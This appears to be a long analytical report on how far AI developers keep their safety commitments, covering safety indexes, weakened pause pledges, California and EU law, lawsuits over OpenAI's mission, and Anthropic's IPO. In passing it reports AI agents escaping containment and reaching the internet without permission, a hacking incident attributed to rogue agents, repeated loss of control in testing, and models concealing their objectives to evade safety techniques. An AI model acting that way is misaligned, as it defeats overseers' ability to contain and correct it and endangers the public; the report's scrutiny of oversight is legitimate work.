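A score of 0 can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without telling anyone. Anthropic, for example, scored 0 on advancing privacy because the researchers found no evidence that it had done so. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to publish details of how they guard their model weights.

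A score of 1 can also mean little. Companies that don't make image or audio models automatically received all four points for labelling AI-generated images and sound. Without those points, Anthropic would have 20 out of 26, or 77%, about the same as Google. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would surely have done so anyway to attract customers, so keeping that promise had no impact.

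The scores also depend on how the commitments are weighted. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for reporting flaws have two, so public reporting counts more than three times as much. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average would fall to 49% and Microsoft would overtake Google, though OpenAI would still be first and Apple last. A difference of a few points between two companies therefore means very little, but a difference of 70 points shows that one published far more evidence than the other.

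### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. These cover test results, governance and plans for extreme risks as well as promises. The institute's staff collected public documents, press reports and companies' answers to a 35-question survey, with a cut-off of June 3. They sorted this evidence by company and indicator and sent it to seven outside reviewers, who are academics and specialists in AI governance.

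Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving each company one letter grade per domain and deciding how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, a plus adds 0.3, and a minus subtracts 0.3), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
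| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Companies scored lowest in the existential safety domain, which covers how well they have prepared for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The top three companies scored above the rest because of their research and support for outside researchers, but the reviewers thought none had a credible plan for controlling such systems. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

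A small difference in grading can change a company's overall letter grade. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the results table, though it appears as a C+ in the Index's text. If four reviewers graded a domain and one had given a grade one full letter higher, the domain score would rise by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04, enough to lift OpenAI to a C+ or Anthropic to a B-. OpenAI's apparent fall from a C+ in the previous edition is therefore weak evidence that it got worse.

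Changing the weights of the domains would rarely change the order of the top three companies, because Anthropic leads in five of the six domains and OpenAI's letter grade is at least as good as Google DeepMind's in all six. However, the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed within a domain.

### Objections to the Index

The institute admits that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. It also can't verify what companies report and has to assume that their official statements are true.

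The Index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, based on evidence up to June 3. By then, one of OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission, a containment failure that an internal team had noticed but the public did not know about. The reviewers' comments were more useful than the grade. OpenAI had disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use, and the Index recommended that it assess the risks of internal use beforehand. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, so it received a criticism that less open companies avoided.

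Answering the survey is also voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, and the other four companies did not. Taking part is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, which is reasonable. But a company's description of its own whistleblowing policy is weaker evidence than what happens to employees who complain, and reviewers found that the record did not match the policy at several companies.

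The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is not neutral either, since it campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A careful company could have honest reasons not to sign. The reviewers assign the grades, but the institute chose them, and some are campaigners themselves. David Krueger, a reviewer who founded the organisation Evitable, calls the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" on the institute's website. Readers who think the extreme risks are small can ignore the existential safety domain, which would raise Anthropic's score to about 2.9, a B-.

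Another objection is that the Index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, such as Mistral. One indicator scores companies on whether they stop users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once users have their own copy. The removal of safeguards is a real risk, so the indicator belongs in a safety index, but it favours closed models. But it can't explain why Mistral came last. Even with Anthropic's grade for current harms, the domain that includes this indicator, Mistral's overall score would be at most about 0.8, or a D-. Mistral has not published a safety framework and did not answer the survey.

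The institute lists other limitations. Standard safety tests miss many real harms, including deaths and psychosis linked to chatbots, so it treats the test results as a floor. Safety culture is hard to see from outside. Letting experts set their own weights uses their judgement but makes the grades less consistent.

Scoring is still worthwhile because most people would otherwise have to read nine companies' documents or trust their press releases. The Index reproduces the evidence its reviewers saw, so readers who disagree with a grade can check it against that evidence. Of its 37 indicators, 35 also appeared in the previous edition, so readers can follow changes over time. A bad mark is usually better evidence than a good one. Anyone can confirm that a company has no published safety framework, but a detailed framework only helps if the company follows it.

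### The pledges to pause

Some of the most important promises in these frameworks were to stop if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided such pledges.

| Company | Earlier pledge | After the revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Pause work on more powerful models whenever its safety measures could not keep up (2023) | It will consider a pause, depending on what competitors do |
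| OpenAI | Stop developing a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards (2023) | It may adjust its requirements in response to competitors |
| Google DeepMind | Put a model on hold, or take extra precautions, if it neared a danger threshold before protections were ready (2024) | The pledge is effectively void, according to the Index |
| Meta | Stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk (2025) | The pledge is weaker, according to the Index |

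The main reason the companies give is competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. OpenAI says it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would announce the change. Google DeepMind argues that its precautions protect society only if other developers take them too.

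This argument could be right, since a pause by Anthropic would achieve little if its customers simply moved to a company with weaker safeguards. But one reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel warned that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom. If four companies each promise to pause if the other three do, they can all keep their promises without any of them pausing.

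The calls for a coordinated pause that Anthropic and OpenAI made in the first half of 2026 have the same problem. Both companies supported having the option to slow down or stop, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms. The proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

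Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, says companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the revised pledges, which allow companies to continue but don't commit them to it. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the months after the Index came out, and Anthropic delayed a training run in November. A company with a weak pledge can still stop, but outsiders can't say in advance when it should, or hold the company to it afterwards.

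### When a revised pledge can still be tested

Companies should sometimes revise their pledges. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first frameworks in 2023, when nobody had much experience measuring dangerous capabilities. Suppose a company promised to pause if a model scored above 80% on a biology exam, then found that models with this score gave no real help to someone trying to make a weapon. The company could publish this finding and replace the exam with a better test, and outsiders could still check whether it kept its pledge.

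An observer can learn more from whether a company keeps a promise to pause than from whether it keeps a promise to "consider" pausing. Suppose a company has promised to pause when a model crosses the threshold, and an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that it takes the pledge seriously. A company that does has a 90% chance of pausing, and one that doesn't has a 20% chance. If the company carries on, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.8, or 1/8, and the observer's estimate falls from 50% to about 11%. If the company has only promised to consider pausing, both kinds of company can hold a meeting and carry on, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 50%.

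A company that changes a threshold a year before any model approaches it is more credible than one that changes it the week before a release. A pledge that depends on what competitors do can still be tested if it specifies which competitors count, which safeguards are comparable and who decides. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment helps a little, because outsiders would know when it was using the exception.

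Many pledges were hard to test even before the revisions. The reviewers found that companies rarely give numbers for their thresholds, that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that outsiders cannot tell who at Google DeepMind has the authority to stop a release. The reviewers also gave credit for detail, such as definitions and threat analysis, so Anthropic's safety framework still received the best grade even though its central promise had become weaker.

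### California makes companies follow their own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) turns some of these pledges into legal duties. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bans misleading statements about whether they comply, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and explain the change. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

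California's AI safety law lets companies write most of their own safety rules. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," says Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The law makes the consequences of breaking a promise more serious, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

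Anthropic and OpenAI each have a legal compliance framework separate from their older voluntary one. Anthropic's compliance framework mainly covers models it has released to customers, while its pledge about pausing is in the voluntary policy. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, California may be unable to enforce that pledge.

The compliance frameworks are weaker in some ways, but the law behind them covers smaller harms than OpenAI's voluntary framework does. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would meet the law's threshold but not OpenAI's.

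### The first complaints under SB 53

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking the law more than once. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk, without the protections against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour that its framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. A clarification published with a model can't be used to test that model, because the company already knows which interpretation it needs in order to comply.

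In September the Midas Project made a simpler allegation. In its Frontier Governance Framework, from May, OpenAI says it will give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says these don't cover loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just demonstrated. OpenAI says it is "confident" it complies with SB 53.

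Anyone can check whether the published reports include the tiers, so this is unusually good evidence of whether a company kept a promise. No court has ruled on whether leaving them out broke the law. If the state proved three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, which OpenAI takes in about every 40 minutes at its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. The harm to its reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

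SB 53 also requires developers to report the most serious safety incidents to the state. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company asked California in August to strengthen the law. This is a welcome change, though a company under investigation gives up little by asking for a stronger law.

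### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, explain how these guide their decisions, and leave a safety margin in case their protections fail. The code is more demanding than SB 53, which requires developers to describe their thresholds but lets them choose what those are. The Index's reviewers found few numerical thresholds in the companies' frameworks, so some signatories may struggle to show that theirs are measurable.

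If a company broke its own framework, that would be evidence that it was not managing its risks as the Act requires, but it would not be a separate offence. The European Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving it incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. It has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge yet.

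Neither law solves the verification problem by itself. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires independent audits. The Index's panel welcomes this but warns that audits can become box-ticking.

### California's lawsuit

The strongest action so far relies on older laws. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026). The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

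The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. The claim is about whether OpenAI kept its promises, but it covers internal policies that outsiders can't normally see as well as the published frameworks. No court has yet tested these allegations.

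The complaint also includes a new figure from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious each incident was, and the state accuses the company of refusing to provide those details. The state had subpoenaed OpenAI in September, which neither Wang and colleagues nor the Future of Life Institute has the power to do.

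## OpenAI's charitable mission before regulators and a court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has authority over OpenAI that he does not have over Anthropic or Google DeepMind, because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, and state attorneys general supervise charities. A charity's directors owe their duty to its mission, while directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance the mission against profit. In Delaware, where the foundation is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

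### How "safely" entered and left the tax filings

US charities describe their mission every year on a public tax form. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) reviewed all nine of OpenAI's forms.

| Tax years | Wording or main change |
| --- | --- |
| 2016 and 2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, help the world build safe AI technology, and share plans and capabilities openly |
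| 2018 and 2019 | The sentence about openness disappears |
| 2020 | "As a whole" disappears after "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 and 2023 | The AI is now to benefit humanity "safely" |
| 2024 | Ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" |

In the filings Gioino lists, "safely" appears only in 2022 and 2023, though she writes that every filing before the 2024 form contained it. The older forms had "safe AI technology" instead. Still, OpenAI mentioned safety in some form for eight years before dropping it from the 2024 form. That form also omits the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been there since 2016. The form came out in November 2025, a month after OpenAI finished restructuring.

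Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the deletion. According to *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, he takes it as an explicit signal that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of product safety. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that its "words and approach changed to serve the same goal". That explanation seems to concern an older rewording, because OpenAI's Charter has had almost the same mission sentence since 2018. OpenAI may simply have copied its long-standing public wording onto the tax form.

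I don't think the deletion of "safely" proves much about OpenAI's priorities. By the same reasoning, adding the word in 2022 would show that the company had started to care more about safety, and nobody argues that. Suppose the chance of switching to the shorter sentence during a restructuring is 50% for a company that has downgraded safety and 35% for one that hasn't. Someone who thought a downgrade was 50% likely before seeing the switch should then think it 59% likely. The deletion of the phrase about financial return is more informative because it matches a change in what investors can earn.

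Ebrahim also argues that if neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety, it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it. But the legal duty does not come from the tax form. OpenAI's agreement with California, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), defines the mission as the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, describes that mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of the technology. Both states also included safety in their conditions for the restructuring.

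### What the foundation owns and what it controls

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, at 100 times the initial investment in Microsoft's case. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit. In late 2024 investors put in another $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. That December OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would not control. After pressure from Attorneys General Jennings and Bonta, it dropped that part of the plan, and in October 2025 both agreed not to object to the rest.

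The foundation received about 26% of the new company's shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft has 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. The foundation also holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and would do so even if it owned only 5% of the company. Ownership and control are therefore separate here, so Ebrahim's inference that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control does not follow.

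That right is limited because other shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, as *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains. The statement is from Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee. The campaign calls the outcome contrary to the charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal.

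It is harder to say whether the public got a fair price. The nonprofit reportedly had only about a 2% stake before, but it was also entitled to everything above the caps. Suppose the caps totaled $500 billion. If OpenAI eventually returned $400 billion to its owners, the nonprofit would get about $8 billion under the old rules and $104 billion under the new ones. If it returned $2 trillion, the nonprofit would get at least $1.5 trillion under the old rules and $520 billion under the new ones. The new deal is better for the charity unless OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders had in mind when they wrote the caps. OpenAI has not published the caps, so outsiders can't calculate this with real figures.

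The foundation, which decides whether a model is safe to release, will also receive an undisclosed number of extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain points out that this gives the charity a reason to favour speed when the public might be better off with caution.

### Which conditions an outsider can check

The memorandum with California has 28 paragraphs, and Delaware's conditions are similar. These are the ones that matter most for the mission.

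| Condition | What an outsider can observe |
| --- | --- |
| The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The rule and the directors' names |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | The rule, which is in the company's public charter, but not the directors' reasons |
| The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop a release, even if the risk thresholds would allow it | That the committee exists, but not necessarily what it decides |
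| The committee's chair and, within a year, at least one more director sit only on the foundation's board | Full compliance, by comparing two lists of names |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Their known business ties, but the company's own board decides who counts as independent |
| The company reports publicly on progress towards its mission at least once a year | Whether there is a report, though OpenAI chooses what to measure |
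| The foundation gives California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission, weaker appointment rights or a move out of the state | Only the change itself, because the notice goes to the attorney general |
| Senior company staff meet the attorney general's office quarterly, and foundation directors are available twice a year | Nothing, unless one side talks about it |

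The strictest duty in the table requires directors to ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions. Suppose a new model would bring in $2 billion next quarter but may have hacking abilities that nobody has tested properly. OpenAI's directors would have to disregard the $2 billion, which directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh against the risk.

In practice, directors may not need to cite the money to justify a release. OpenAI holds that giving people useful AI early serves its mission, and that it has to stay at the cutting edge to have influence. A director who wanted the $2 billion could therefore find a mission argument for almost any release, and might sincerely believe it. Only a record made at the time could show whether the board had seriously considered the risk. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to insist on such records for important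 safety decisions.

The committee's power is similarly hard to judge because the September 2024 document that defines it was not public at the time of Not For Private Gain's assessment. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the reported explanation came from the company's safety chief, so it is unclear whether the committee played any part. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded better containment before the Hugging Face attack if it had known about the warning signs.

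Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The obvious counterexample is November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors protested. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't make the decision last, so formal appointment rights don't show whether a second attempt would succeed.

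The state is the only outside observer for several conditions. It can hire experts at the foundation's expense to examine major transactions, and it reserved all its rights if OpenAI's information turned out to be wrong. Bonta sued both the company and the foundation over the Hugging Face attack thirteen months after his office signed the memorandum. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. The complaint's title page lists no charity laws, so the case may never test whether the foundation fulfilled its duty to the mission.

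The suit raises doubts about how much information even the state can get from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to. He also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the state's account is right, the meetings and notices in the memorandum give the public less assurance than they appear to.

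### The critics' report card

In October 2026, a year after the deal, a group of critics who had opposed it published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades OpenAI against the memorandum and the law. They write that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits. Given these views, the facts they collected deserve more weight than their verdicts.

They conclude that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for the board but not their intent. Two of the foundation's eleven directors sit only on its board: Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. The two directors OpenAI added in July, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards.

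These facts are easy to confirm, and they show that OpenAI complied. They also support the criticism. If Kolter and Christiano thought the company was neglecting its mission and wanted to replace its directors, they would need the votes of at least four people who are themselves company directors. Overlap has some benefit, since people who attend the company's meetings know what it is doing. The memorandum lets Kolter observe those meetings, which is meant to provide the same benefit.

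The critics dismiss Christiano's appointment as probably a public relations move. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain had published five signs to look for over the following year. One was a new independent director with relevant expertise, which it said would be evidence that the nonprofit took its responsibilities seriously. Christiano plausibly qualifies, and a test set before his appointment is fairer than one chosen afterwards. The other signs were an independent chief executive for the foundation, proper staff for the safety committee, more openness, and directors who take their two separate loyalties seriously.

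The safety part of the card is weaker. According to the card, OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. But the card's longer explanation gives a period of roughly two years, and OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, well before the restructuring. A company can also close a team and move its members elsewhere. The number of people and the amount of computing power devoted to safety would be better evidence, if OpenAI published them.

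The critics also say the memorandum requires the foundation to give its safety committee adequate staff and resources. It contains no such requirement. It gives the foundation the right to free services and staff from the company, but the foundation decides whether to use them for the committee. The lack of a requirement looks like a gap in the agreement, since a few part-time directors can't closely follow a company that runs AI agents around the clock.

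The most specific findings concern conflicts of interest. The critics cite documents that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and describe three business relationships:

- OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own equity in Cerebras.
- OpenAI has been in talks to buy power from Helion Energy, in which Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion.
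- Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, a software company that is one of OpenAI's business partners.

They call this a pattern of "self-dealing" and report that a US House committee is investigating and that ten state attorneys general have asked the stock market regulator to look into it. A personal stake creates a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that OpenAI overpaid or that anyone acted improperly. OpenAI may need chips and power from these companies whoever owns them. To judge the contracts, an auditor would ask who approved each one, whether the people with stakes took no part in the decision, and what rival suppliers had offered. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies but does not require OpenAI to publish this information.

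OpenAI's defence of its record is broader than the card's categories. OpenAI says its mission requires it to advance AI's capability, safety and positive impact together, and that it needed the new structure to compete with richer rivals. On safety, Pusateri points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. These are real steps by the company, but they don't show whether the foundation has ever made it do something it did not want to do.

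### The lawsuit that ended on a deadline

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, had sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the founding mission and enriched themselves. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. To win on that claim, he had to show that his donations came with binding terms about their use, and that OpenAI had broken them.

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks, and Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) summarises both sides. Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" after 2019 by moving its staff and intellectual property into the business, and that it abandoned openness and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations had no conditions attached, so there was no trust to breach.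 They said Musk had himself supported a for-profit arm, left after the others refused to give him control, and was now trying to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI.

Musk asked for up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, and for the removal of Altman and Brockman. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had missed the three-year deadline to sue, which began when he knew, or should have known, about the conduct he complained of. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case, including a claim that Microsoft had assisted the breach.

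No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. The Decoder (2026) reports that jurors answered only the timing questions on the verdict form. Both sides claimed more than the jury found. OpenAI's lead lawyer said the finding confirmed that the suit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, while Musk said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that only the date was in dispute. Jurors could have reached the same verdict whichever side was right, so it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI kept to its mission.

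Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His prospects look poor. Gonzalez Rogers said that the timing was a question of fact and that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. Even if Musk won, he would have shown only that he sued in time, and a court would still have to decide whether there was a trust and whether OpenAI broke its terms.

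The trial was still useful to outsiders, because it put internal documents and sworn testimony on the public record. Few people could bring another case like it, because most never donated to OpenAI. A member of the public who thinks the foundation is failing its mission has to persuade an attorney general to act.

### What $167 billion measures

OpenAI often presents the foundation's wealth as a benefit of the restructuring. The foundation had $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and about $167 billion in assets by the end of that year, making it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Of those assets, $140.2 billion is in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion is in rights to more shares.

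Nearly all of this is therefore a claim on OpenAI's future profits. If the $140.2 billion is a 26% stake, the whole company was worth about $540 billion. In March 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion, which would make the stake worth about $220 billion, ignoring any dilution from new shares. The charity gained some $80 billion on paper in three months, but that gain did not itself help any patients or pupils. Counting the foundation's assets as progress on the mission means counting OpenAI's valuation twice.

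The OpenAI Foundation's wealth makes large benefits possible, and they would come from grants. In 2025 the foundation awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, an average of roughly $200,000 each. That is about $1 for every $4,000 of its $167 billion in year-end assets. The comparison is a little unfair because the foundation received its shares only in late October and can't spend them without selling or borrowing. US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation and has no such obligation, but the rate is a yardstick for later years. At 5%, it would give more than $8 billion a year, about 200 times what it gave in 2025.

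OpenAI also announced in October 2025 that the foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and technical work on AI resilience, but did not say when the foundation would pay it out. At its 2025 rate of giving, the foundation would take about 600 years to do so. It has since hired staff and started programmes, so its giving has presumably risen, but without a deadline it is hard to hold the foundation to its commitment.

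A useful account of the giving would list each grant's recipient, the amount paid and what changed as a result. The recipients matter because the foundation and the company can have different interests. Not For Private Gain warns that the foundation might avoid research that exposes risks in OpenAI's models, or fight unemployment by teaching people to use ChatGPT. If a charity received $1 million and spent $300,000 of it on OpenAI's products, the list should include that too.

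Results take longer. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced work on AI forecasting for smallholder farmers, which is a good candidate for measurement. The foundation could offer the forecasts to a random half of the villages first, compare the two groups' harvests after a season, and weigh any gain against the cost of the grant.

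## Anthropic's stock market filing and the case for commercial success as a means

No charity controls Anthropic, and the public has been able to buy its shares since November 2026. In its initial public offering (IPO), Anthropic and some existing owners sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $94 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

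Anthropic argues that making money on this scale serves its mission. In its account, revenue pays for frontier models, the most capable available, which let it do safety research and give it influence. Rivals then copy its safety practices, and governments write them into law. The gains must also outweigh any harm from speeding up the AI race. In September, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic wanted to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that by operating this way Anthropic could make AI less risky overall than if the company did not exist. This claim about impact fails if any of the steps fails.

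### Does revenue pay for frontier models?

This step has the best evidence. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the amended filing that Lévesque cites. It spent about $1.04 for every dollar it took in. The filing also reports a loss of about $80 billion, but Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this came from notes that investors could exchange for shares. The recorded value of those notes rose with Anthropic's value, but no cash left the company. He puts its cash flow in the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion and its cash on hand at $131 billion.

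AI development has to be paid for somehow. Google can fund its models from advertising instead of selling AI, but Anthropic has no rich parent company to fund its models.

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company with commitments this large can't easily choose to grow slowly, even if its mission calls for it.

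### Do frontier models make safety research and influence possible?

Research on frontier models would support this step if it found dangers that weaker models don't have, and there are signs that it does. Anthropic warns in the filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Researchers can't study this behavior in a model that is too weak to show it. However, Anthropic adds that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result", so more capable models may also make safety research harder.

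Researchers may also not need to work for a company that builds frontier models. METR, an outside evaluator that doesn't sell a rival to Claude, now has six staff studying Anthropic's models from inside the company. If evaluators with such access make discoveries as important as those of developers' own researchers, the world needs developers that let researchers in, whether or not those developers lead on safety. Anthropic can fairly reply that it offered this access before OpenAI did.

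The evidence on Anthropic's influence is mixed. Amodei was among the AI executives who met President Trump at the White House in September 2026, but in February Trump had said he was ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Better evidence would be a government policy that changed because Anthropic argued for it.

### Do rivals and laws follow?

Amodei thinks safety practices spread between companies through recruiting. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't report how often this has worked or failed, and he has an obvious interest in claiming that it works.

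The public record partly supports this step. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published safety frameworks in that order between 2023 and 2025, and California now requires the largest developers to have one. OpenAI's pledge on outside evaluators also followed Anthropic's. In both cases, rivals had other reasons to act, such as pressure from governments. Developers can also copy weaker commitments, as when several weakened their pledges to pause.

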